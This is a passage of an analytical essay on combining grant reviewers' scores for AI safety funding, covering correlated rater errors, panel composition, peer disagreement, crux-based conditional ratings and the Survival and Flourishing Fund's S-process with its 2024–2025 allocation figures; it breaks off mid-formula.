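Independence is the first assumption to fail when ratings cluster, because raters who share a worldview also share its mistakes. Having them rate separately doesn't help much, since people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways (*The hybrid confirmation tree*, 2026). Shared sources of error can even increase agreement while making it a worse guide to accuracy (*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, 2018).

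The second condition fails when most of the panel errs in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. A weighted average of the two figures could be at most 8.6%, so no choice of weights would have brought the forecast close to the outcome.

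Averaging also gives more influence to raters who use more of the scale, which is easier to miss. Suppose one rater gives A a 4 and B a −4, while another gives A a −1 and B a 1. The averages are 1.5 and −1.5, so A ranks higher, as the first rater prefers. Similarly, a camp that thinks a few agendas matter enormously will outweigh an equally large camp that scores cautiously. The funder could divide each rater's scores by the spread of those scores, but that would also erase evidence of a sincere belief that some agendas matter far more than others.

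Even when every condition fails, a simple average has an expected squared error no larger than that of one rater picked at random with equal chances. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) uses this comparison to define a wise crowd, which is one whose combined judgement has the smaller expected squared error. In the earlier table, two raters gave organisation A an 8 and two gave it a 2. If its true value is 8, the average of 5 has a squared error of 9. A rater picked at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 36 the other half, or 18 on average.

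A funder who doesn't know which camp is right does better to average the ratings than to pick one rater at random. Averaging protects against picking the wrong rater, but a larger panel doesn't increase that protection. A hundred more raters from the same two camps, in the same proportions, would leave the average at 5.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose n raters make errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two raters correlate at r. The error in their average then has variance

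σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With m fully independent raters, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twelve raters with r = 0.5 are worth 12/6.5, or about 1.85. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 12 raters | 100 raters | Limit |
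|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.71 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

The r here is easy to confuse with the r in the Spearman-Brown formula, where a higher value means more reliable ratings. Spearman-Brown uses the correlation between raters' scores and assumes that their agreement reflects the proposal itself. The effective number uses the correlation between raters' errors. A funder can calculate the correlation between scores from a table of ratings, but calculating the correlation between errors would require knowing the true value of each AI safety grant, which nobody does.

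The formula shows why a second camp is so valuable. Suppose errors correlate at 0.5 within a camp and not at all between camps. Twelve raters from one camp are then equivalent to 1.85 independent raters, while six from each are equivalent to 3.43. With eleven from one camp and one from the other, a simple average is equivalent to only 2.15, because the one rater's score gets a twelfth of the weight. Raising that weight to about 35% would increase the figure to 2.83. These figures assume that the camps' errors are unrelated. If both camps share a mistake, as the forecasters did about the Olympiad, averaging their ratings won't remove it, even on a balanced panel.

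### The panel's hidden credence

When raters agree about an agenda's value in each world, averaging their scores is the same as scoring the agenda at their average credence. In the two-agenda example, a rater with credence p that prosaic methods scale gives the prosaic agenda 1 + 9p and the theoretical one 8 − 7p. Both are straight lines, so the average score lies on the same line as the individual ones. If optimists have a credence of 0.8 and pessimists 0.2, a panel of twelve produces these averages:

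| Optimists | Pessimists | Average credence | Prosaic agenda | Theoretical agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.65 | 6.85 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.45 | 5.05 | 4.85 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 4.60 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.35 | 4.15 | 5.55 |

A panel of four with three optimists gives the same result as the first row. If a pessimist replaces one of five optimists on a panel, the theoretical agenda takes the lead, even though nobody has learned anything about either agenda. Whoever chooses the panel therefore also sets the credence, usually without writing it down.

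Recruitment can change that number a lot. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If a fund recruited its raters through the same newsletter, its ratings would reflect those beliefs as well as the raters' judgement of the proposals.

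Balancing the panel is still a choice about how to weight each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had as many sceptics as concerned participants, and the midpoint between the two groups' final medians for an existential catastrophe was about 10%. With three concerned participants for every sceptic, a weighted average of the medians would have been about 15%. An even split was sensible for studying disagreement, but it isn't evidence that the true probability is near the midpoint. Drawing raters at random from the field would still require someone to decide whether the field includes academic machine learning researchers or campaigners for a pause.

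### Agreement for opposite reasons

So far the raters have disagreed only about which world they are in. When they also disagree about what an agenda would do in each world, averaging their ratings can produce a misleading consensus.

Suppose two people rate a project that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The first has a credence of 0.9 that companies will act on the results, and values the project at 5 if they do and 0 if they don't. The second has a credence of only 0.1 that companies will act. This rater thinks that companies willing to act would run the tests themselves, so the project is worth 0 in that world. If companies ignore the results, though, the project is worth 5 because it will alarm governments. Their scores are

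rater 1: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

rater 2: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The scores match perfectly. But their average credence is 0.5 and their average value is 2.5 in each world, so pooling the two separately gives

0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, and the others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing that way of life. Mongin argues that because the citizens' reasons contradict each other, their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, though it gives no reason to refuse either.

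Whether the testing project should score 4.5 or 2.5 depends on whether a rater who is right about the companies is also likely to be right about the values. There are four ways to combine one rater's credence with one rater's values. The project is worth 4.5 if the same rater is right about both, and 0.5 if one is right about the companies and the other about the values. Pooling credences and values separately gives the average of the four, 2.5, which treats being right about one question as no evidence of being right about the other. That seems too pessimistic if both of a rater's answers come from a good understanding of how companies behave, and about right if one is a forecast about companies and the other a guess about governments. The funder can't tell which is the case, because it sees only two scores of 4.5.

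The choice between averaging scores and pooling credences and values separately can change which project gets funded. Suppose a rival project is worth 3 in both worlds. Both raters prefer the testing project, and it has the higher average score, but a funder who pools credences and values separately will choose the rival. Mongin discusses a theorem showing that this conflict is general. Suppose raters multiply credences by values, differ in their credences and disagree about which of two outcomes is better. A funder who wants to reason the same way and respect every unanimous preference must then copy one person's credences or one person's values. Under a slightly stricter unanimity rule, even that doesn't work. Averaging scores respects unanimous preferences, but the result may not follow from any single view of the world.

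### Weighting by camp or by the funder's credence

If a panel has three optimists and one pessimist, a funder could average the ratings within each camp, then average the two results. This brings the scores back from 6.85 and 3.45 to 5.5 and 4.5. The method also has some statistical support, since the effective-number calculation gave a lone dissenter much more than a proportional share of the weight.

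Weighting camps equally requires deciding what counts as a camp. If the funder splits the optimists into people who favour interpretability and people who favour control, and counts them as two camps, the average credence rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the scores become 6.4 and 3.8. A group can therefore gain weight by splitting, and a crank with no followers gets as much weight as a school with a hundred careful members. A camp's size should count for something when its members have reached their conclusions separately. In the example with eleven raters and a dissenter, the best weight for the dissenter was 35%, compared with 8% if every person counts equally and 50% if every camp does. That figure depends on assumed correlations, which a real funder would have to guess.

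A funder could instead use its own credence in each crux. This has the advantage of being open about a choice that the funder was making anyway, and the result doesn't change when a rater drops out. It is tempting to do this by weighting the camps, but that gives a different answer. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that prosaic methods scale and gives the optimists 70% of the weight. Since even the optimists are only 80% confident, the scores reflect a credence of

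0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

and the prosaic agenda gets 6.58 instead of 7.3. To apply its own credence, the funder needs conditional ratings from the raters.

A funder that doesn't trust its own judgement has good reason to rely on experts about what an agenda would achieve, because judging that takes technical knowledge. It has less reason to rely on them about the big cruxes, where experts disagree so much that the funder has to choose among them or find a way to combine their views. But a funder with a strong view on the cruxes may have picked raters who share it. If it then treats their agreement as confirmation, it counts the same opinion twice.

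### Weighting by forecasting record or expertise

An analyst could weight raters by how well they answer questions whose true answers are known. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer calibration questions of this kind from their field, along with the questions of interest. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, the analyst scores experts on the calibration questions and gives the better performers more weight on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* covers 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, and performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. But this comparison uses the same questions that set the weights, which favors the performance weights. A proper test would use the questions of interest, whose answers rarely become known.

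The main problem with weighting AI safety raters by skill is that nobody can observe a reduction in risk or settle the biggest cruxes before superhuman systems exist. A funder can therefore test raters only on related questions and hope that their skill carries over.

So far, there is only weak evidence that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate. In the survey of 2025 AI progress, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later. Weighting people by these records would therefore have changed a panel's average very little. The tournament result rests on only 38 questions,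 many of them about unlikely events or slow-moving trends, on which assuming no change beat most individuals.

Individual forecasting records vary. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. These are good results, but they cover only staff who agreed to publish their names, and they don't settle much about the distant future. As Epoch AI notes, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real-world ability. That person could tie with someone who has short timelines on every question about next year's test scores, even if the two disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

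Giving one type of forecaster more weight isn't reliable either. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than domain experts did. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. If a funder had weighted superforecasters heavily in 2022 to offset the experts' faster forecasts, the same weights would now have the opposite effect.

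Ratings could also be weighted by the rater's expertise, but the evidence for doing so is thin. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them did about as well as weighting them equally. In a few studies where experts ranked each other, the rankings correlated negatively with performance. This is a second-hand summary of sparse data from other fields, but it is a reason to be wary of letting a field's most respected people set the weights.

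Experts also tend to favor their own approach. People who think mathematical theory is hopeless seldom specialize in it, so most specialists in theory believe in it. Their knowledge is more useful for judging whether a particular project would work if theory turned out to be needed than for judging whether theory will be needed, which depends on how well other methods work. A funder could reasonably give specialists extra weight on the first question but not on the second.

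### Disagreement between peers

A funder with its own view still has to decide how far to change it when a capable rater disagrees. Philosophers have debated this problem as "peer disagreement". In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defines a peer as someone you think would be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. He argues that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own, a position called the equal weight view.

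Elga's main argument uses a series of horse races. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a hundred close finishes and disagree about each one. If one of them assumes he has a 70% chance of being right each time, he will conclude that he was right about 70 times and is therefore the better judge, even though neither friend has learned any of the results. Elga considers this absurd. A fund could easily do the same thing by remembering every disagreement with a rater as the rater's mistake.

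Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that two people whose equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees should trust neither reading over the other, but he denies that this holds for judgement in general. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7, another has a slightly lower one, and each recognises that the other's credence is also a reasonable response to the same evidence. Kelly sees no reason for either to move. A defender of the equal weight view who insists that they must would have to say that the evidence permits exactly one credence, which is hard to believe about anything as uncertain as the future of AI. On Kelly's "total evidence" view, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and what peers have concluded from it.

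Many philosophers reject the equal weight view. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who holds the view should therefore lower their confidence in it.

For a funder, the harder problem is deciding who counts as a peer. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who have opposite politics and disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion and doesn't consider her a peer. AI safety camps are in much the same position. A funder who trusts prosaic methods will probably think that a pessimistic rater is also wrong about deception, the speed of AI progress and the value of theory. Each disagreement makes the funder and the rater seem less reliable to each other.

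Ann could try to set aside the whole cluster of issues before judging Beth, but Elga thinks she would then be setting aside too much of her outlook to have any definite opinion of Beth. The equal weight view therefore doesn't settle what to do in disagreements that deep. Under this view, people should move most towards those who already agree with them on related questions, which is a problem for a funder trying not to rely on its own camp.

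*Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (Christensen, 2011) discusses a requirement of accounts that favour moving towards the other side in a disagreement: a person must assess that side independently of their own reasoning about the disputed matter. Under this requirement, a funder can't conclude that a rater is a poor judge because she thinks prosaic methods will fail. The funder can use evidence such as her short-term forecasts, whether she can state the other camp's case accurately, and whether she has noticed flaws that a proposal's authors later admitted. The Forecasting Research Institute's studies found little difference on the first two measures between people with high and low estimates of AI risk. That doesn't prove the camps are equally reliable about the long-term future, but it leaves a funder with little independent reason to give either one no weight.

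The funder doesn't always need an exact weight. In the two-agenda example, the ranking changes at a credence of about 0.44. An optimistic funder at 0.8 would have to give the pessimists' 0.2 more than 60% of the weight before the theoretical agenda came out ahead. A pessimistic funder at 0.2 would switch to the prosaic agenda after giving the optimists 40%. Equal weighting would leave the optimist's ranking unchanged but reverse the pessimist's. So for this choice, only the pessimist has to decide whether the other camp's members are really peers.

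The number of opinions also matters if they are independent. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have separately reached a different answer, their opinions should far outweigh one's own. But if 99 raters all learned their views from the same few essays, they might count as only one or two independent raters under the effective-number formula.

### Rating first, credences second

Most of these difficulties come from asking one number to carry both a rater's judgement of an agenda and their beliefs about the world. A funder can separate them:

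1. Choose a few cruxes and ask every rater what each agenda would be worth under each answer.
2. Average these conditional ratings across the whole panel to reduce noise.
3. Set a credence for each crux separately, and apply the same credences to every agenda.

In a partial precedent from forecasting, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI progress would become given certain hypothetical results.

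Suppose three optimists and a pessimist give these conditional ratings on an open-ended scale:

| Agenda and world | Optimist 1 | Optimist 2 | Optimist 3 | Pessimist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic, if prosaic methods scale | 12 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Prosaic, if they don't | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Theoretical, if prosaic methods scale | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Theoretical, if they don't | 7 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

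All four raters contribute to every mean, which reduces the noise from individual ratings, but their three-to-one split doesn't determine the credence. The funder can then report that the prosaic agenda ranks first at any credence above 0.44. A colleague who disagrees about scaling can use the same table with a different credence. If new evidence later changes the credence, nobody has to score the proposals again.

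The funder could set the credences using its own judgement, a separate group of forecasters or an average of the camps. None of these avoids the weighting problems described above, but the funder would have to argue about one visible number for scaling, instead of letting the choice of raters and their dozens of scores settle the matter.

### Where the procedure fails

The procedure works best when raters agree about values and disagree about credences. If the optimists thought theory was worth 2 in the world where prosaic methods fail and the pessimist thought it was worth 20, the mean of 6.5 would depend on the panel's composition, as an ordinary score does. The funder should compare the camps' conditional ratings before averaging them and, if they differ, look for a further crux.

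Researchers may never find enough cruxes for this approach. In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Even one of the best cruxes would barely have narrowed the gap between the groups. Adding cruxes also quickly increases the work for raters, since five yes-or-no cruxes have 32 combinations of answers, and rating 20 agendas under every combination would take 640 scores from each rater.

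Cruxes also interact, so averaging them one at a time loses information. Suppose one rater gives a 0.8 chance that prosaic methods scale and a 0.8 chance that policy can delay AI, while another gives 0.2 to both. Both raters treat the two questions as independent, so each gives a 16% chance that prosaic methods fail but policy can delay AI, which is the world where a delay is most valuable. If the funder averages the credences first, it gets 0.5 for each question and a 25% chance of that world. With the values used earlier for the governance agenda, this raises the agenda's score from 3.3 to 3.75. To avoid this, the funder has to ask raters for the probability of each combination of answers.

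Averaging credences can go wrong even for a single crux if raters know different things. Mongin shows this with an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each gives a 5% chance that the total is even, because that would require the other person to have drawn white too. The average is therefore 5%, but an observer who understands the set-up can infer from the two answers that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

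A milder version could easily happen in AI safety. Suppose two raters start at 0.5 on whether prosaic methods scale, and each learns privately of a different failed experiment that lowers their credence to 0.3. If the experiments are independent evidence, someone who knew about both would have a credence of about 0.16, but averaging the two ratings gives 0.3. The remedy is to have raters share their evidence before they state their credences, though discussion risks conformity. Mongin suspects that a single exchange of opinions wouldn't be enough in more complicated cases.

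The second step also treats any unusual rating as noise. Suppose three raters think the theoretical agenda would be worth 4 if prosaic methods fail, and a fourth gives it 20 because she knows of a technique the others have never heard of. The mean is 8, the same as if all four had rated it 8, so a funder who looks only at the mean won't know to ask her why she rated it so high.

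## Funding what one reviewer champions

A rater who scores a theory project at 20 when three colleagues score it at 4 may know something they don't, but averaging the scores gives her view little influence. Under a champion rule, which funds whatever at least one rater strongly favours, her support alone could get the project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses something close to this rule, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"), to advise the donor Jaan Tallinn.

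### How the S-process works

1. An applicant usually enters by winning a speculation grant, an advance that a trusted "speculator" approves before the round starts.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing the value of every additional dollar. In its simplest form, the curve needs three inputs: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and how the line bends in between.
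3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values each further dollar that a given recommender directs.
5. A simulation gives $1,000 to the recommender who ranks highest on Tallinn's curves, and it goes to the best remaining option on that recommender's own curves. Both sets of curves are then updated, and the step repeats until the money runs out.
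6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The simulation never compares one recommender's numbers with another's. A recommender who doubled every number would direct the same grants, so the S-process removes most of the distortion that lenient raters cause in an ordinary average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the system as generally favouring "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that excite everybody. Since 2024, the system has also included a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves, scaled so that each person has equal influence. It accounted for about a tenth of the money in 2025.

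### A round with two recommenders

Suppose one recommender is optimistic about prosaic methods and the other is pessimistic. They value each successive $100,000 to three applicants like this:

| Applicant | Optimist: first | Second | Third | Pessimist: first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

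The funder has $600,000 and trusts them equally, so they take alternate turns. With turns of $100,000 instead of $1,000, the round is short enough to write out:

| Turn | Recommender | Pays for | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Optimist | Interpretability | 9 |
| 2 | Pessimist | Theory | 9 |
| 3 | Optimist | Governance | 8 |
| 4 | Pessimist | Theory | 7 |
| 5 | Optimist | Interpretability | 6 |
| 6 | Pessimist | Theory | 5 |

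Theory ends up with $300,000, interpretability with $200,000 and governance with $100,000. On the last turn, the pessimist would have preferred governance if it had still been unfunded, since its first $100,000 was worth 6. But the optimist had already funded that, and the next $100,000 was worth only 3. A published table would show the pessimist giving governance nothing.

With only $200,000, the round would stop after two turns and governance would get nothing, even though its first $100,000 has the highest average value (7, compared with 5 for interpretability and 4.5 for theory). A synthetic mean recommender with the same $200,000 would fund governance first, then interpretability.

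Recommenders can also gain by being dishonest. If the optimist enters zeros for governance, the pessimist funds governance on the last turn, and the optimist has another $100,000 for interpretability. Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, thinks people can game the system somewhat, but that it would be obvious, and says the fund's recommenders are unusually good at coordinating not to. *Lightcone Commons*, which uses a version of the S-process, reduces the temptation by making people who want to fund the same thing split the cost in proportion to how much money they are giving away.

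### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

In both 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two tracks of three. Freedom Track recommenders look especially for work that prevents concentrations of power, and Fairness Track recommenders for work that empowers the disempowered, but every track can fund any eligible applicant. The 2024 figures below come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the 2025 figures from its announcement for that year.

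| Recommended ($ thousand) | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2024 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI, 2024 | 313 | 11 | 21 | 37 | 383 |
| FAR AI, 2025 | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| All applicants, 2024 | 11,780 | 3,290 | 2,260 | 1,690 | 19,010 |
| All applicants, 2025 | 14,970 | 13,990 | 1,800 | 3,580 | 34,330 |

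MIRI's 2025 result seems to reflect the champion rule. One track of three people accounted for 97% of the total, and the Fairness Track and the synthetic mean contributed nothing. FAR AI, which does safety research, looks like the opposite case, an organisation that many recommenders like fairly well. Nearly three quarters of its money in 2025 came from the synthetic mean. Of the 88 recommendations listed for 2025, 30 came entirely from a single track.

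MIRI's rise from $54,000 to $1,607,000 doesn't reliably measure how much the result depends on who is asked. The two Freedom Track recommenders who made their names public, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years. The third was anonymous each time and may have changed. The Main Track's named members were all new in the later year, but two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. The S-process doesn't let recommenders fund organisations with which they have a conflict of interest, so the Main Track's $46,000 probably reflects the opinions of four people at most.

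The Freedom Track also directed more than four times as much money in 2025 as in 2024. At its 2024 share of 1.6%, MIRI would have received about $230,000 in 2025, but its share rose to 11%. MIRI had also shifted from research towards policy and communications, so recommenders weren't judging quite the same thing.

MIRI's total rose thirtyfold in 2025, but most of the increase was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave an equal amount. Matching pledges were new that year, and the fund's algorithm gave applicants who accepted them a boost to reflect the outside money. MIRI's unconditional money rose only fourfold, to $215,000, and MIRI had already received all of it as a speculation grant.

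The boost might also have helped FAR AI, which chose a rate that required outsiders to give $4 for every $1 from Tallinn. But it can't fully explain the synthetic mean's large contribution, because two other organizations chose the same rate and the synthetic mean contributed only $40,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and nothing to the Effective Institutions Project.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It scheduled the main results for September and the others for the end of November. A third table in the same format would show whether MIRI's 2025 total was a lasting change, but it would have most of the first two tables' limitations.

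### Allocations are not ratings

A recommender's rating of an organisation is an entire curve, but the tables show only how many dollars came from each track by the time the money ran out. Very different curves can produce the same dollar amount.

The synthetic mean's allocation to MIRI was zero, which has at least two possible explanations. The average recommender may have thought little of MIRI, or may have valued its first few hundred thousand dollars of funding highly but seen less use for more after the Freedom Track had given $1.56 million. Similarly, the Main Track's contribution to FAR AI may have fallen from $313,000 to $63,000 because its members liked FAR AI less, or because the synthetic mean's allocation came first.

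The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a rerun of the simulation with another $15 million to distribute, which gives some indication of the missing part of the curves. MIRI would have received $160,000 more and METR $1,210,000 more. The original round recommended almost three times as much for MIRI as for METR, but the larger budget would have brought both to about $1.76 million. The large difference in the 2025 table therefore depends on the size of the budget.

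Even the total may differ from what an organisation received. In 2024, the round recommended $32,000 for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab in Australia, which had already received a speculation grant of $480,000 and kept it. The $32,000 alone doesn't show that one person had been willing to advance the lab fifteen times as much.

The tables also combine the recommenders in each track, so the $1,561,000 for MIRI could have come from one enthusiast or from three people who agreed. Recommenders may publish their own curves, and a set of those would be much better evidence of who agrees with whom than the tables are.

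### Agendas that only one camp understands

The case for a champion rule is strongest when a panel disagrees because of worldview. In the earlier example with nine optimists and three pessimists, prosaic work averages 6.85 and theory 3.45. A funder who backs whichever has the higher average will never fund theory, however good the proposals are. If each recommender directs an equal share of the money, the pessimists can spend up to a quarter of it on theory.

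The rule also makes the result depend less on who joins the panel. Under the S-process, replacing one optimist with a pessimist changes who directs a twelfth of the money. If funding were decided by average score, the same replacement could change the winner and redirect the entire budget.

The S-process also helps specialists. If only one recommender understands a mathematical proposal, the others' scores mostly add error, and averaging them in can keep it from being funded. Open Philanthropy faced a version of this problem in 2017, when one very positive review persuaded it to raise MIRI's grant. The S-process doesn't need every recommender to understand every proposal, which becomes more important as the number of applications grows. According to Mowshowitz, recommenders dealt with more than 200 in 2026.

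An agenda that none of the twelve recommenders believes in gets nothing, however many people outside the panel support it, so Tallinn's choice of recommenders limits which camps can have a champion. Even a champion who makes no careless errors may value a project more than the funder should. In the same example, each pessimist values theory at 6.6, but a funder with a credence of 0.5 would value it at 4.5. Funding the pessimist's favourite means acting on a belief that the funder only half shares, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly extra money for the prosaic agenda loses its value.

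### The highest of six noisy scores

Now suppose that all six members of a panel share a worldview and disagree only because of noise. Each score is the project's true value plus an independent error from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest of the six errors is usually well above zero, with an expected value of about 1.27σ.

That can be a lot. If a single score has a reliability of 0.25, similar to a Norwegian science reviewer's, the error variance is three times the variance in true quality. The standard deviation of the errors is then √3, or 1.73, times that of quality, and the highest of six scores overstates a project by

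1.27 × 1.73 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations of quality

A thoroughly average project would typically have one admirer who placed it in the top 2%.

If every project were overstated by exactly 2.2, the ranking would be unaffected, and a funder could correct for it with a higher threshold. But the size of the largest error varies from project to project. Its variance is 0.42σ², compared with 0.17σ² for the error in the average of six scores. With σ² three times the variance in quality, the reliabilities are

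highest score: 1 / (1 + 0.42 × 3) ≈ 0.44

average score: 1 / (1 + 0.17 × 3) ≈ 0.67

So a funder who ranks projects by their highest score pays for six raters and gets the reliability of an average of about 2.4.

The rule also favours projects that are hard to judge. If two projects are both worth 3, but reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 3 for the second, their highest scores will average about 4.3 and 6.8 respectively. A vague proposal in an unfamiliar field could beat an equally good one with a clear plan just because reviewers' guesses about it vary more.

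A project in the S-process needs only one recommender whose error is large and positive, much as it would under a rule that picked the highest score. The S-process never compares recommenders' numbers, however, and that recommender must also prefer the project to everything else still unfunded. How much this condition protects the funder depends on the competition for money, because the overestimate needed to get a project funded is mild when money is plentiful and larger when it is scarce. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that he struggled to find worthy applicants in his first round, in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the round could fully support.

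Recommenders also have little time. The fund expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round, which is nine minutes per application if there are 200 applications and no meetings. Mowshowitz says he has always spent more, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time. In a critique called *SFF is very suboptimal*, another 2026 recommender estimates that the grants probably have more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. That is one person's guess, and it doesn't separate the effect of the champion rule from the effect of haste.

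### Projects that others think are harmful

If one reviewer's support gets a useless project funded, the funder loses the money, but a harmful project also hurts other people. Some AI safety work carries this risk, such as research that also makes AI more capable, or a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against regulation.

Suppose a project would do harm worth −2, and each of six recommenders estimates its value with an independent error of standard deviation 2. Any one of them has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one does is

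1 − 0.84⁶ ≈ 65%

and with twelve recommenders it is 87%. The average of the six estimates would come out positive less than 1% of the time. This is the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member misjudges badly enough, and adding careful, well-meaning members makes that more likely.

Requiring a second supporter would reduce the 65% to about 24%. It would also block every good project that only one recommender understands, which is the kind the one-supporter rule is meant to protect.

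The curse is weaker if recommenders' errors are correlated, because six people who make the same mistake are no more likely to make it than one. But the problem remains when recommenders hold opposed worldviews. A recommender who is sure that alignment will fail might fund a campaign that everyone else expects to backfire. She may be right, and giving the others a veto would let one camp suppress another. When the worst outcome is a useless project, the funder can treat her grants as a bet and limit their size. A limit helps less when the project could do harm, because even a small grant can do a lot of damage.

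### Discussion, disendorsement and budgets

The first of the S-process's three safeguards against a mistaken champion is discussion, which can correct factual mistakes before the curves are final. In the 2021 round, recommenders also dropped many of the grants that others considered harmful. But discussion can just as easily silence a lone expert, and another group might have settled on a different answer, as in the mock NIH panels.

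Recommenders can also publicly disendorse a grant, but they rarely do. The 2025 list marks two of its 88 recommendations as controversial for this reason, and the 2024 list marks one. Perhaps few grants provoke serious objections by the end of a round, or perhaps people dislike criticising colleagues' choices in public. Disendorsement warns other donors but doesn't block the funding. The biotech company Ovelle Bio received a recommendation of $667,000 in 2025 although at least two recommenders disendorsed it.

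The synthetic mean accounted for $108,000 of that sum, so averaging might not have blocked the grant either. If recommenders can't enter values below zero, an average treats "harmful" and "useless" alike. One recommender's 30 and five zeros average 5, even if some of the five would have entered −50. Allowing negative values could capture those objections, but it would also give each recommender a way to block rival projects.

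The funder's power over budgets is the strongest of the three safeguards. In the example with two recommenders, giving the pessimist two of the six turns instead of three would move $100,000 from theory to governance. Tallinn has used this power on a much larger scale. In 2025, the fund expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but the Freedom Track received $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. The amount per recommender was $4.7 million in the Freedom Track, $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track.

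Those differences probably mattered more to the final grants than any single recommender's enthusiasm. They mean that the funder still has to judge between worldviews in the S-process, because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders weight their opinions much as a weighted average would. He can at least judge the recommenders after hearing them argue, which is easier than judging every project. But if he gives the most money to recommenders who already think as he does, the rule will protect only the unusual opinions he finds plausible.

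### Checking a champion's score

The champion rule is worth most when the champion's high score comes from a worldview or from knowledge that the others lack, and least when it comes from noise. A funder can partly check which it is before paying. Suppose a recommender who gives projects an average of 3 gives one of them a 9. If r is the correlation between her scores for the same projects on two occasions, her expected second score for this one is

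3 + r × (9 − 3)

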